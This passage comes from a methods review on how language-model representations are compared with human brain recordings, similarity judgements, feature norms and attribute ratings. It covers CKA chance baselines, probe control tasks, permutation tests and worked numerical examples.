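Rahbar also compared the real brain data with a shuffled copy, with no model involved, and got a CKA of 0.204. The number follows from the size of the table. Rahbar had reduced thousands of voxels to *k* = 128 dimensions, which is the table's rank. Each dimension is a list of *n* = 627 numbers, one per sentence, and so defines a direction in a space of 627 dimensions. If the *k* dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the formula for CKA simplifies to

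CKA = (1/*k*) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos²(*u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)

where *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are the directions in the two tables. The squared cosines between one direction and a full set of *n* perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared cosine between two unrelated directions averages 1/*n*. The sum has *k*² terms, which gives

CKA ≈ (1/*k*) × *k*² × (1/*n*) = *k*/*n* = 128/627 ≈ 0.204

Subtracting the column averages removes one dimension, so the exact average chance score is *k*/(*n* − 1), which is nearly equal to *k*/*n* here. At ranks of 32, 64, 128 and 256, Rahbar measured chance scores of 0.051, 0.102, 0.204 and 0.409, all within about 1% of *k*/*n*. Researchers usually choose the rank to preserve as much of the brain data as they can, and doubling the rank doubles the chance score.

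Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the chance score for any two tables, including those with unequal variances:

average CKA after shuffling = √(*d*₁*d*₂) / (*n* − 1), with *d* = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here the λs are the variances of a table's uncorrelated dimensions, and *d* is its effective number of dimensions, which is *k* if *k* variances are equal and close to 1 if one variance is much larger than the rest. A model whose sentence vectors vary mainly along a few directions therefore has a low chance score, which explains how Pythia could score 0.095 before alignment, well below 0.204. For this reason, Rahbar warns against subtracting *k*/*n* from a model's score.

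The baseline does apply to the noise ceiling, which compares two halves of the participants after reducing each half's data to 128 dimensions. Rahbar calculated the ceiling separately for experiments with 243 and 384 sentences, then averaged the results, weighted by number of sentences. *k*/*n* is 0.53 and 0.33 for those experiments, with a weighted average of 0.41. If the halves' dimensions also have equal variance, two halves with nothing in common would score about three quarters of the 0.54 ceiling. A figure such as "62% of the ceiling" then means very little, a problem that debiased CKA avoids.

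### Untrained models, static embeddings and word frequency

An untrained model has the same design as the model under study but random parameters, so it has learned nothing. Its vectors still carry information about its input. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) traced an untrained GPT2-XL's success at predicting one set of brain recordings to the length of each sentence and its position in the passage. The sum of the token vectors grows with sentence length, and even random position vectors make sentences in the same position resemble each other. Similarly, in a list of concepts, an untrained model will place "dark green" closer to "dark red" than to "pale red", because "dark green" and "dark red" share a token. If the untrained model matches the human data nearly as well as the trained model does, learning from text explains little of the score.

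Static embeddings show how much of the agreement one fixed vector per word can produce. Xu and colleagues compared their models with fastText, with vectors adjusted to dictionary senses, and with vectors from BERT, an early transformer, averaged over every occurrence of a word in a large body of text. The averaged BERT vectors help separate the benefit of a transformer's training from that of context. Static embeddings lack vectors for some words and phrases, so a fair comparison requires scoring the language model only on those they cover.

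Two models with similar scores may predict different parts of the human data. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, therefore fitted baselines and language models together, and calculated the share of the language model's score that the baseline accounts for:

share = 1 − (*R*²(both) − *R*²(baseline)) / *R*²(model)

If a static embedding has an *R*² of 0.20, a language model has 0.22 and the two together have 0.25, the language model adds 0.05 to the static embedding. The static embedding also accounts for the other 0.17 of the language model's *R*², or 77% of it.

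Raw word frequency is an even simpler baseline, with one number per word. It matters because frequency affects models' vectors and people also know common things better. For RSA, the researcher can use the difference in log frequency as the distance between two words, then correlate the model's distances with the human ones while holding frequency constant. If *r*ₘₕ is the correlation between model and human distances, and *r*ₘ and *r*ₕ are their correlations with the frequency distances, the partial correlation is

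(*r*ₘₕ − *r*ₘ*r*ₕ) / √((1 − *r*ₘ²)(1 − *r*ₕ²))

With *r*ₘₕ = 0.40, *r*ₘ = 0.50 and *r*ₕ = 0.30, it drops to 0.30.

### Random labels for probes

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself, using the model's vectors only to recognise the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that used vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label words as nouns, verbs or one of 43 other grammatical types. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

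A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's extra 0.1 points of accuracy on the real labels are poor evidence about what ELMo encodes, because the network could learn almost any labelling. Cutting its middle layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

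The control also changed the comparison between layers. These are the linear probe's results, with an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors as a baseline:

| Source of vectors | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe trained on the second layer is barely more accurate than one trained on the untrained network. But random labels are harder to learn from the second layer, which suggests that its probe relied less on recognising individual words and more on grammatical information in the vectors.

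Selectivity is only a rough guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives every word one fixed random label, unlike real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, which complicates comparisons between models.

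The original control is also too easy to pass in most studies of concepts. If each concept occurs once and the test uses new concepts, memorising labels can't help, so even a very flexible probe will fail on random labels. The control should instead preserve the shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success or failure from vectors at different positions in a model's reasoning. A probe could do well by learning which positions tend to lead to success, so the control shuffles the labels only among vectors at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still scored higher in all 50 cases. Ratings of how dangerous things are can likewise be shuffled within categories, which keeps the average danger of animals and of tools the same.

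### Counting independent units

The 8,128 distances that RSA computes from 128 concepts aren't independent observations. Each concept contributes to 127 of them, so one odd vector affects all 127. A standard significance test that treats the distances as independent would give a *p* of about 0.007 for a correlation of 0.03. Shuffling the concepts rather than the individual distances accounts for the dependence, because it moves all of a concept's distances together.

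In a separate study in the same paper, Rahbar found a direction in a multilingual model for each of 17 languages that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, then added one language's direction while the model processed another language. This strengthened the model's preference for grammatical sentences, though the effect appeared weaker for more distant languages. When Rahbar tested this trend by shuffling the 272 ordered pairs of languages, *p* was 0.0006. But each language appears in 32 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. When Rahbar shuffled the languages instead, *p* rose to 0.155.

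Scores can differ because some measurements are less reliable than others. In the same study, a probe trained on one language worked less well on more distant ones, with a correlation of −0.66 between accuracy and distance. But in four languages, the probe did no better than chance even on the language it was trained on, and those four were among the five most distant from the rest. Excluding them weakened the correlation to −0.47, but it also narrowed the range of distances, so the data can't show which change weakened the correlation. Human ratings can also differ in reliability. If people agree less about abstract words than about animals, a model will tend to score lower on abstract words even if it represents both equally well, so each group needs its own noise ceiling.

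### Can the method identify the right model?

Several models can pass all these controls, and papers often conclude that the best scorer is the most human-like. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested that inference with simulated participants. They took twenty vision models, which process photographs and not text, and fitted each to 4.5 million odd-one-out judgements from THINGS. The fit multiplied a model's vectors by a table of weights, *W*, chosen to make dot products between the new vectors predict people's choices. Number the three images in a judgement 1, 2 and 3, and let *s*₁ be the dot product between images 2 and 3, *s*₂ the one between 1 and 3, and *s*₃ the one between 1 and 2. The probability that image 1 is the odd one out is

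P(1) = exp(*s*₁/*T*) / Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*)

The constant *T* controls how random the choices are. People's choices match the majority of other participants 67.8% of the time, and Avitan and Golan set *T* so that simulated answers were equally variable. They then generated answers from one fitted model, fitted all twenty models to those answers from scratch, and checked whether the model that generated the answers predicted new ones best.

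In Avitan and Golan's simulations, the model that generated the data was also the one that predicted it best in fewer than 80% of cases, even with 4.2 million judgements for fitting. With 100,000 judgements, which they regard as typical of smaller experiments, the rate was below 50%. Picking a model at random would be right 5% of the time.

The cause is the freedom in *W*, which has a million weights for a model with 1,000 units. These weights can stretch, shrink and mix the model's dimensions until its similarities look quite unlike the originals. Fitting twenty models to the same human judgements makes them more alike, and noise in the answers hides much of the remaining difference. The model that generated the answers also has to relearn its weights from limited data. If it had to change a great deal to resemble people, another model that started out closer to them may fit its answers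 more easily. One model, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly scored best on answers that other models had generated. Giving every model the same number of weights didn't help.

Without *W*, the original vectors made the source easier to identify but predicted people's answers much less accurately. The rates depend on these twenty vision models and may differ for language models, but the same problem should arise because a researcher can fit a language model's vectors in the same way. Identifying the source is also harder in real studies than in the simulation, because the answers come from a human mind, which is not among the candidates.

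### A checklist for reading a paper

1. Look for the score on shuffled human data, with the choice of layer repeated for every shuffle. Without it, treat the size of the score as unknown, especially for uncorrected CKA.
2. For uncorrected CKA on data reduced to *k* dimensions, work out *k*/*n*, and do the same for the noise ceiling.
3. Check that the score comes from items that played no part in training, fitting or choosing the layer.
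4. Compare the score with those of an untrained model, a static embedding and word frequency on the same items, and look for what the language model adds to them.
5. If the paper uses a probe, find out how well it does on random labels that keep the obvious shortcuts, such as category.
6. Count the concepts, people or languages, and check that the significance test shuffles those and not the pairs.
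7. If the paper ranks models after flexible fitting, ask whether the method could pick out the right model in a simulation.

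## Comparison with human similarity judgements

Asking people how similar two things are is the most direct way to map their concepts, but the answers depend on how they understand the question. For years the most common test of word vectors was WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that Lev Finkelstein and colleagues published in 2001. They asked people to score each pair from 0 for "totally unrelated" to 10 for "VERY closely related", and to treat opposites as similar. Coffee and cup scored 6.8, higher than car and train.

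Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, objected that these instructions confuse similarity with relatedness. Coffee and a cup are only related, while a cup and a mug are similar because they have the same shape and purpose. Related words also occur together in text, so a model that captures only which words share a topic will place "coffee" close to "cup", which raises its score on WordSim-353.

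Hill and colleagues designed SimLex-999 to measure similarity alone. They took 900 of the 999 pairs from a free-association database, in which people had written down the first word that another word brought to mind, so most of the pairs are related to some degree. The instructions gave cup and mug as synonyms, alligator and crocodile as nearly synonymous, and car and tyre as related but not similar. About 50 of the 500 American participants rated each pair. "Smart" and "dumb", which people readily associate, scored only 0.6 out of 10. When 100 new participants rated the WordSim-353 pairs under these instructions, the average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07.

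The models of 2014 did poorly on the new SimLex-999 test. Their correlations with its human ratings ranged from 0.10 to 0.41, whereas one of them had a reported correlation of 0.71 on WordSim-353. The neural models did even worse on the third of word pairs that people associate most strongly. More recently, Xu and colleagues obtained 0.46 with static fastText vectors and 0.78 with LLaMA3-70B.

LLaMA3-70B predicts the average SimLex-999 rating slightly less well than a typical human rater does. Its score is higher than 0.67, the average correlation between two raters, which Hill and colleagues took as the ceiling for the dataset. However, the model is compared with the average of at least 36 raters, which is far more reliable than any one rater. If two raters correlate at 0.67, one rater should correlate with the average of many at about √0.67 = 0.82, and a perfect model should correlate with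 it at close to 1.

### Triplets and the THINGS photographs

People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 6 may be another's 4. The triplet task avoids this problem because people only have to pick the odd one out. The third item also provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato. With milk and a table, people will probably group the tomato with the milk, since both are food. With milk and wine, they may group the two drinks together. With lipstick and a rock, someone might group the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

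The THINGS participants judged photographs of objects without names or captions. The researchers combined the objects at random, so each appeared alongside many different others. Zheng and colleagues analysed the first 1.45 million judgements. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) released the full set of 4.7 million in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*.

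### From triplets to a map

The human map of THINGS comes from a method that Zheng and colleagues introduced, called sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE). It gives each object *i* a vector *x*ᵢ whose entries are all zero or positive. Each entry is meant to be the degree to which the object has some property. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their vectors, and the probability that a person groups *i* with *j*, leaving *k* as the odd one out, follows the same rule that Avitan and Golan later used, without their constant *T*:

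P(*i*, *j*) = exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ) / (exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ) + exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ₖ) + exp(*x*ⱼ · *x*ₖ))

Suppose the only two properties are being food and being red, and the vectors are (1.5, 1) for a tomato, (1.5, 0) for milk and (0, 1.5) for lipstick. The dot products are 2.25 for tomato and milk, 1.5 for tomato and lipstick, and 0 for milk and lipstick. The formula gives a 63% chance that people group the tomato with the milk and a 30% chance that they group it with the lipstick. If a rock with the vector (0, 0) replaces the milk, the chance that they group the tomato with the lipstick rises to 69%.

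To fit the vectors to real judgements, the method maximises

Σ log P(chosen pair) − λ Σ *x*

where the first sum covers all the judgements and the second covers every entry in every vector. The second term is a penalty on all entries above zero, so the fit gives an object a property only if doing so helps to predict people's choices. Zheng and colleagues began with 90 dimensions. The penalty shrank 41 of them to almost nothing, which left 49. Since no entry can be negative, properties can't cancel each other out, and researchers can usually name a dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

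Hebart and colleagues derived 66 dimensions from the full 4.7 million judgements, including "animal-related", "red" and "tubular". Their map predicts 64.1% of the choices not used to fit it, where chance is 33.3% and the noise ceiling is about 68%. The number of dimensions depends on the method and the amount of data. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) predicted the same judgements almost equally well with only 35 dimensions (63.97%, compared with 64.12% for SPoSE).

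Studdiford and colleagues used a different method, ordinal embedding, to map their models' answers to the triplet questions. If a model chooses *j* over *k* as the closer match to *i*, the point for *i* should be nearer to *j* than to *k*. With *d* for the distance between two points and a constant μ to allow for noise, the probability of that answer is

P = (μ + *d*ᵢₖ²) / (2μ + *d*ᵢⱼ² + *d*ᵢₖ²)

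If the squared distances are 1 to *j* and 4 to *k*, and μ is 1, the probability is 5/7, or 71%. Fitting adjusts the points to make the model's actual answers as probable as possible. Unlike the axes in SPoSE, the resulting axes have no individual meaning, but this doesn't matter if the next step is a Procrustes comparison, which rotates the map anyway.

The number of answers needed grows in proportion to *n* · *d* · log₂ *n*, where *n* is now the number of items and *d* the number of dimensions. The map has *n* · *d* coordinates to work out, and log₂ *n* is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers it takes to find one item's place in an ordered list of *n*. For 128 items in 30 dimensions,

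128 × 30 × log₂ 128 = 128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880

Studdiford and colleagues print the formula with the logarithm squared, which would give 188,160, but their stated minimum of 26,900 matches the version without the square, which gives 26,880. They set aside 20% of each model's 35,000 answers for testing, leaving 28,000 for the fit. The theory gives only the rate at which the number of answers needed grows, up to an unknown constant, so 26,880 is a rule of thumb, and a model that answers erratically would need more.

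### Two models on the human triplets

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the 4.7 million human triplets to two models that are now several generations old. ChatGPT-3.5 received the name and a short description of each object, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. Du and colleagues then fitted SPoSE to each model's answers and kept 66 dimensions for both models to match the human map, so the matching number of dimensions is not a finding.

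| | ChatGPT-3.5 (text) | Gemini Pro Vision (images) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices predicted by own map | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions easy to name, out of 66 | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Dimensions correlating above 0.4 with a human one | 31 | 42 | – |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

The prediction scores measure how well each map predicts further choices by the same model, not choices by people. Du and colleagues report scores of 87%, 86% and 95% of the noise ceiling, but guessing alone would reach about half the ceiling. Subtracting chance from both the scores and the ceiling gives 74%, 74% and 91%.

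To measure agreement with people, Du and colleagues used every possible triplet of 48 objects. They counted how often each pair was grouped together and correlated the model's counts with the human ones. The correlation was 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, and 0.70 for Qwen2-VL 7B, which also takes images. The models differ in more than their access to images, so the comparison can't show how much the images contributed.

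Ten members of the team proposed names for the dimensions after looking at the objects with the highest weights. People are good at finding a theme in any set of pictures, but dimensions fitted to random vectors had no interpretable theme, which makes the high counts of interpretable dimensions more convincing. The matches with human dimensions are weaker than the word "match" suggests, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variance.

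ChatGPT-3.5's map had no dimensions for colour or shape, whereas the human map had separate ones for red, white and black. ChatGPT-3.5's map divided some categories more finely than people did, separating frozen treats from hot drinks and wild animals from livestock. Gemini's map had dimensions for roundness, graininess and dense collections of small things, but still none for red or black. It also merged the human dimensions "animal-related" and "disgusting" into one that Du and colleagues labelled "insect-related".

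The setup probably explains some of ChatGPT-3.5's neglect of colour. People saw a particular red object, while the model received a general description that might not mention colour. Du and colleagues found that descriptions of the individual photographs brought the text model closer to people. Their main comparison therefore doesn't show whether the model lacked knowledge of colour or had it but wasn't prompted to use it.

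Researchers have since begun to train models to match human conceptual structure. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) does this for multimodal models, using dimensions derived from human behaviour. Agreement after such training is not evidence about what models learn from ordinary text and images.

### Definitions in, concepts out

Xu and colleagues took their vectors from a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and produces the matching word, "moon". Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of single words. Each prompt contained one or more worked examples (a description, an arrow and the matching word), followed by a new description and an arrow. They read the vector at the last arrow, in the next-to-last layer, just before the model produced its answer. LLaMA3-70B gave the right word or a listed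 synonym for 79.5% of the THINGS objects after one example and for 89.5% after 24.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model was simply copying from its examples. They put the test description among the examples, paired with a wrong label such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word.

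LLaMA3-70B matched people's choices on 52.4% of the THINGS triplets, and fastText on 43.5%. After subtracting chance from both the scores and the noise ceiling, these results are 56% and 30% of the ceiling. Xu and colleagues also tested sense vectors, which combine word2vec with information from WordNet, a database of word meanings. These scored 49.7%, so a much older method with added dictionary knowledge achieved about 70% of LLaMA3-70B's advantage over fastText.

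Xu and colleagues assigned each object to whichever of 23 categories had the nearest average vector, leaving that object out of the average. This put 90.6% of objects in the right category, compared with 85.1% for sense vectors and 77.9% for fastText. The definitions must have helped, since some of them state or nearly state the category, and the static vectors were made without such text. Among the THINGS definitions that Studdiford and colleagues list, a badger is a "sturdy carnivorous burrowing mammal" and a baseball is "a ball used in playing baseball".

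The SimLex-999 result may have a similar problem. Xu and colleagues took those definitions from WordNet, which groups synonyms under one definition, so the model may have received the same text for both words in a pair such as "vanish" and "disappear". The results show that LLaMA3-70B can turn a definition into a vector whose neighbours are largely the ones people would choose, but they are weaker evidence of how the model represents a word without its definition.

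LLaMA3-70B was least accurate on triplets that people had judged mainly by colour or texture. Du and colleagues similarly found that ChatGPT-3.5 made little use of colour. Xu and colleagues point out that people blind from birth also differ markedly from sighted people in their knowledge of colour, which suggests that language is an inefficient way to learn about colour.

### What similarity judgements miss

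SPoSE gives each pair of objects one fixed similarity, so a third object affects the predicted choice only through its own similarity to the other two. In the model, the third object can't make a shared feature matter more, as a lipstick presumably makes redness matter more to someone looking at a tomato. The fitted similarities are averages over random contexts, and most random triplets mix very different things, so many of the answers depend on broad categories.

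Zheng and colleagues tested how much agreement depends on recognising categories by choosing 48 objects from 48 different categories, so that no two objects in a triplet obviously belonged together. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 59.2% for SPoSE and from 49.3% to 42.5% for the best text-based vectors. The text-based vectors lost over 40% of their advantage over guessing, so much of their success on ordinary triplets seems to have come from recognising categories. Agreement also varies by category. Studdiford and colleagues found that their models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food, and worse on words with several meanings.

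The human map is also an average over people who disagree. When Hebart and colleagues gave the same triplet to many people, about 68% chose the most popular answer. When they gave it to the same person twice, the person repeated their first choice 86% of the time. That figure may be somewhat high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and some people probably remembered their answer. Even so, much of the apparent noise in the pooled data is probably stable disagreement between people. A model that reached the noise ceiling would match the majority, but might not organise objects the way any individual does.

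Models can be less consistent than people. Du and colleagues repeated 1,000 triplets at least 14 times each and found that ChatGPT-3.5 gave its most common answer only 65% of the time, even though they had set the model to respond with almost no randomness.

A prompted model might also give the similarity ratings people give without organising its concepts as people do. Many texts mention that lions and tigers are both big cats, and a model can repeat this when asked about similarity. SimLex-999 has been public since 2014, so the ratings themselves may be in the training data. Du and colleagues compared the similarities in Llama 3.1's answers with those between its last-layer vectors and found a correlation of 0.55. The two sets correlated about equally well with human judgements (0.51 and 0.49), so they must partly match different aspects of those judgements.

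Reading the vectors directly isn't conclusive either. Xu and colleagues caution that models produce text one token at a time and don't necessarily draw on these conceptual representations to do so. Better evidence would come from finding the same structure when a model does a different task, such as listing what an object is made of or used for.

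## Predicting human feature lists and attribute ratings

Similarity judgements show which things people group together, but not why. Psychologists therefore also ask people to list a thing's properties, or to rate it on one attribute at a time. Researchers can use these data to test a model for specific knowledge, such as whether it ranks a whale as larger than a mouse.

### How researchers collect norms

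To create feature norms, researchers show participants a word such as "brush" and ask them to write down its properties, for example that it has bristles. Two widely used sets come from the psychologist Ken McRae and colleagues and from the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB). Both sets keep a feature for a concept only if at least five participants listed it (Derby, Miller and Devereux, *Feature2Vec*, 2019). Each concept becomes a vector that records how many participants listed each feature, and nearly all the entries are zero.

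Later norms cover more kinds of words or use a different task. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (Chronis, Mahowald and Erk, 2023) describes two of them. Erin Buchanan and colleagues included verbs and abstract words, and split answers into single words, so "found in kitchens" became "found" and "kitchen". Jeffrey Binder and colleagues chose 65 attributes in advance to correspond to known patterns of brain activity, and had people rate how relevant each was to a word. For example, "song" might score high on hearing and low on vision.

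| Norms | Words | Features | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 541 concrete nouns | 2,526 | Listing |
| CSLB | 638 concepts | 2,725 | Listing |
| Buchanan | Over 4,000, some abstract | 3,981 | Listing |
| Binder | 535 | 65 | Rating |

A zero in a feature list means only that too few people mentioned the feature, whereas a low rating is a judgement that the attribute hardly applies. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "has a long neck". Most people list it for giraffes and swans but few other things, yet when asked directly, most agree that it is also true of a duck, a beer bottle and a cello. People leave out what seems obvious or unremarkable. In the lists Suresh and colleagues collected, 78% of features belonged to just one concept, which makes things look far less alike than people think they are.

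A model that predicts "has teeth" for "cat" may be marked wrong because no participant listed that feature. One solution is a verification step, in which people judge whether each feature is true of each concept. Researchers at Leuven in Belgium did this for 295 animals and artefacts, with four raters making hundreds of thousands of judgements each, which is too much work for most studies.

### From word vectors to features

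A probe can try to predict a word's whole feature list from its vector. Derby and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with static GloVe embeddings. The first was a regression that compresses each word's 300 numbers into 120 and predicts from those how many people listed each feature. The second was their own method, Feature2Vec, which keeps the word vectors fixed and learns a vector for each feature in the same space, so that "has wings" ends up near the birds. With *w* for a word's vector and *f* for a feature's, training maximises

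Σ log σ(*f* · *w*) + Σ log σ(−*f* · *w*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The first sum covers the word-feature pairs that people listed. The second covers words paired with randomly drawn features. The method treats these pairs as false but gives each one less weight. Some are presumably true but unlisted, so gaps in the human lists affect the training as well as the test.

For a concept with *K* listed features, Derby and colleagues took the model's top *K* predictions and counted how many were on the list. On 141 McRae concepts kept out of training, Feature2Vec recovered 35.3% of the features and the regression 33.0%. On 138 CSLB concepts, the figures were 44.3% and 40.7%. Feature2Vec recovered over 90% of the features for the words it was trained on.

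These percentages understate what the vectors contain, but by an unknown amount, because some of the predictions scored as wrong really are wrong. For "dragon", which isn't in the CSLB norms, Feature2Vec's top ten predicted features included both "is big" and "is small". Derby and colleagues also cite earlier work in which static embeddings were better at predicting categories (an apple is a fruit) than properties (it is red or round).

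Static embeddings can't give different features to different senses of a word. The McRae norms have separate feature lists for the senses of 20 ambiguous words, including "hose" for watering and "hose" for leggings. Chronis and colleagues fitted mappings from BERT's vectors to the norms without using these words, then used the mappings to predict the words' features in sentences such as "I watered my flowers with the hose." The best mappings reached an average precision of 0.50, a score that is higher when the listed features rank above the others. When BERT's vectors for a word were averaged over many contexts, they predicted features only about as well as static embeddings, so BERT's advantage is in distinguishing senses.

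### Projecting words onto a scale

Regression needs human data for the fitting. *Semantic projection* needs none, because it builds the scale out of words. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, subtract the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" to get a direction *s*, and find a word's position along it:

position = *w* · *s* / ‖*s*‖

Suppose the space has two dimensions, with "large" at (4, 1) and "small" at (1, −3). Then *s*, which is "large" minus "small", is (3, 4) and has length 5. If "horse" is at (2, 3), "tiger" at (6, 0) and "mouse" at (1, 1), the position of "horse" on the size scale is (2 × 3 + 3 × 4)/5 = 3.6. "Tiger" is also at 3.6, and "mouse" is at 1.4. "Horse" therefore has the same position as "tiger" on this scale, even though it is closer to "mouse" in the full space. If "dangerous" minus "safe" is (4, −3), the positions for danger are −0.2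 for "horse", 4.8 for "tiger" and 0.2 for "mouse". The same vectors can therefore order the animals differently for each attribute, which a single similarity score can't do.

Grand and colleagues defined each scale using GloVe vectors for three words at each end, such as large, big and huge against small, little and tiny. They averaged the nine differences between opposing words and projected the items' vectors onto the result. About 25 people rated the items in each of 52 combinations of category and attribute, such as animals by size. The median correlation between projections and average ratings was 0.47, or 0.61 after adjusting for disagreement among raters. Correlations ranged from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender.

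The projection put pairs of items in the same order as people did a median of 65% of the time. The paper reports this as 90% of the ceiling set by agreement between people, which was 73%. Guessing would get 50%, however, so the projection achieved only about two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

Both ends of the scale matter, since projecting onto the "large" end alone lowered the median correlation to 0.18, and projecting onto the "small" end alone lowered it to zero. The choice of words also matters, because the nine differences that make up a scale point in fairly different directions. The average angle between each one and the mean of the others is 57 degrees. A low correlation may therefore mean that the researcher chose poor words for the ends rather than that the information is missing.

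The text used to train an embedding also affects how well it matches human judgements. In *Context Matters*, Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019) trained word2vec on about 70 million words of Wikipedia articles on nature. Its similarities among ten animals correlated with human judgements at 0.71, compared with 0.15 for word2vec trained on all of English Wikipedia, nearly thirty times as much text. They report that the nature embedding also predicted feature ratings better. Ten animals is a very small sample, but the result fits the idea that people rating animals are thinking about nature, while a general embedding also reflects other uses of animal names, such as in "bull market" or the names of football teams.

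### Asking the model for features

Researchers can also give a chatbot the human task directly. In the simplest version, they ask it to list features, and in a second step they ask whether each feature is true of each concept. Early models made strange mistakes. *Human-Machine Cooperation for Semantic Feature Listing* (Mukherjee, Suresh and Rogers, 2023) reports that a version of GPT-3 answered that alligators are not green but can be used to suck up dust.

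Most features are false of most things, so a model that always answered "no" would be right most of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore scored answers with *d*′, a measure from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true features that the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false ones it accepts. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that accepts 90% of the true features and 10% of the false ones has a *d*′ of 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. One that accepts 98% of the true features but 40% of the false ones scores lower, at 2.31.

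Google's FLAN-T5 accepted many false features. Mukherjee and colleagues corrected some of its errors with human data on other concepts. Features tend to occur together, so if most of the model's answers about a new animal fit a reptile, the method can overrule a stray "yes" to fur. The correction raised *d*′ for both animals and tools, and the improvement remained significant when they withheld up to 70% of the human data.

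### Do different tasks give the same structure?

If a model has a single organisation of concepts, that organisation should appear in every task the model does. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, using 15 tools and 15 animals (reptiles and amphibians). They derived a three-dimensional map of the 30 concepts from each of three tasks: listing and verifying features, making triplet judgements, and rating the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. They then used a Procrustes comparison to measure how much of the variation in one map another map explained.

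The human maps matched well, although the features came from Dutch-speaking Belgian students and the other judgements from Americans years later. The feature and triplet maps shared 96% of their variation, the feature and rating maps 84%, and the triplet and rating maps 72%. GPT-3's maps matched the human ones much less evenly:

| GPT-3's map | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
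| Features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's rating map accounted for less than half the variation in its maps from the other two tasks. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people draw on a common core of knowledge in all three tasks, whereas a transformer may organise concepts differently for each prompt because its vectors depend on the surrounding text.

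However, most of the problem comes from the task that used a seven-point scale, and GPT-3 may simply have been bad at using the scale. Its feature and triplet maps shared 72% of their variation, the same as the least similar pair of human maps. The high figures are also largely due to how easy it is to separate reptiles from tools. GPT-3's verified features probably contained many errors, because it answered "yes" for 45% of all 17,400 pairs of concept and feature.

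Asking some models to reason step by step brought them closer to people and made some of them more consistent, but none approached human consistency. GPT-3 and the other models in the study are several generations old, and later models are much better at rating words, so the finding may not hold for them.

### Ratings of senses and movements

Feature lists mix many kinds of knowledge, whereas rating norms separate them. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with two large sets of ratings. The Glasgow norms cover 5,553 words, and the study used seven of their scales: valence, dominance, arousal, size, gender, concreteness and imageability (how easily a word brings an image to mind). For the Lancaster norms, people rated how strongly they experience nearly 40,000 words through each of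 six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions with each of five parts of the body. The two sets share 4,442 words.

The models received nearly the same instructions as people. When asked how strongly it experienced a word, ChatGPT kept replying that it had no body, so the researchers asked instead how strongly human beings experience it. They then treated each word's ratings within a domain as a vector and used RSA to compare the models with individual people. The paper prints the average correlations on its plots, and the pairing with models here is the one that fits its statistical tests:

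| Model | Non-sensorimotor | Sensory | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
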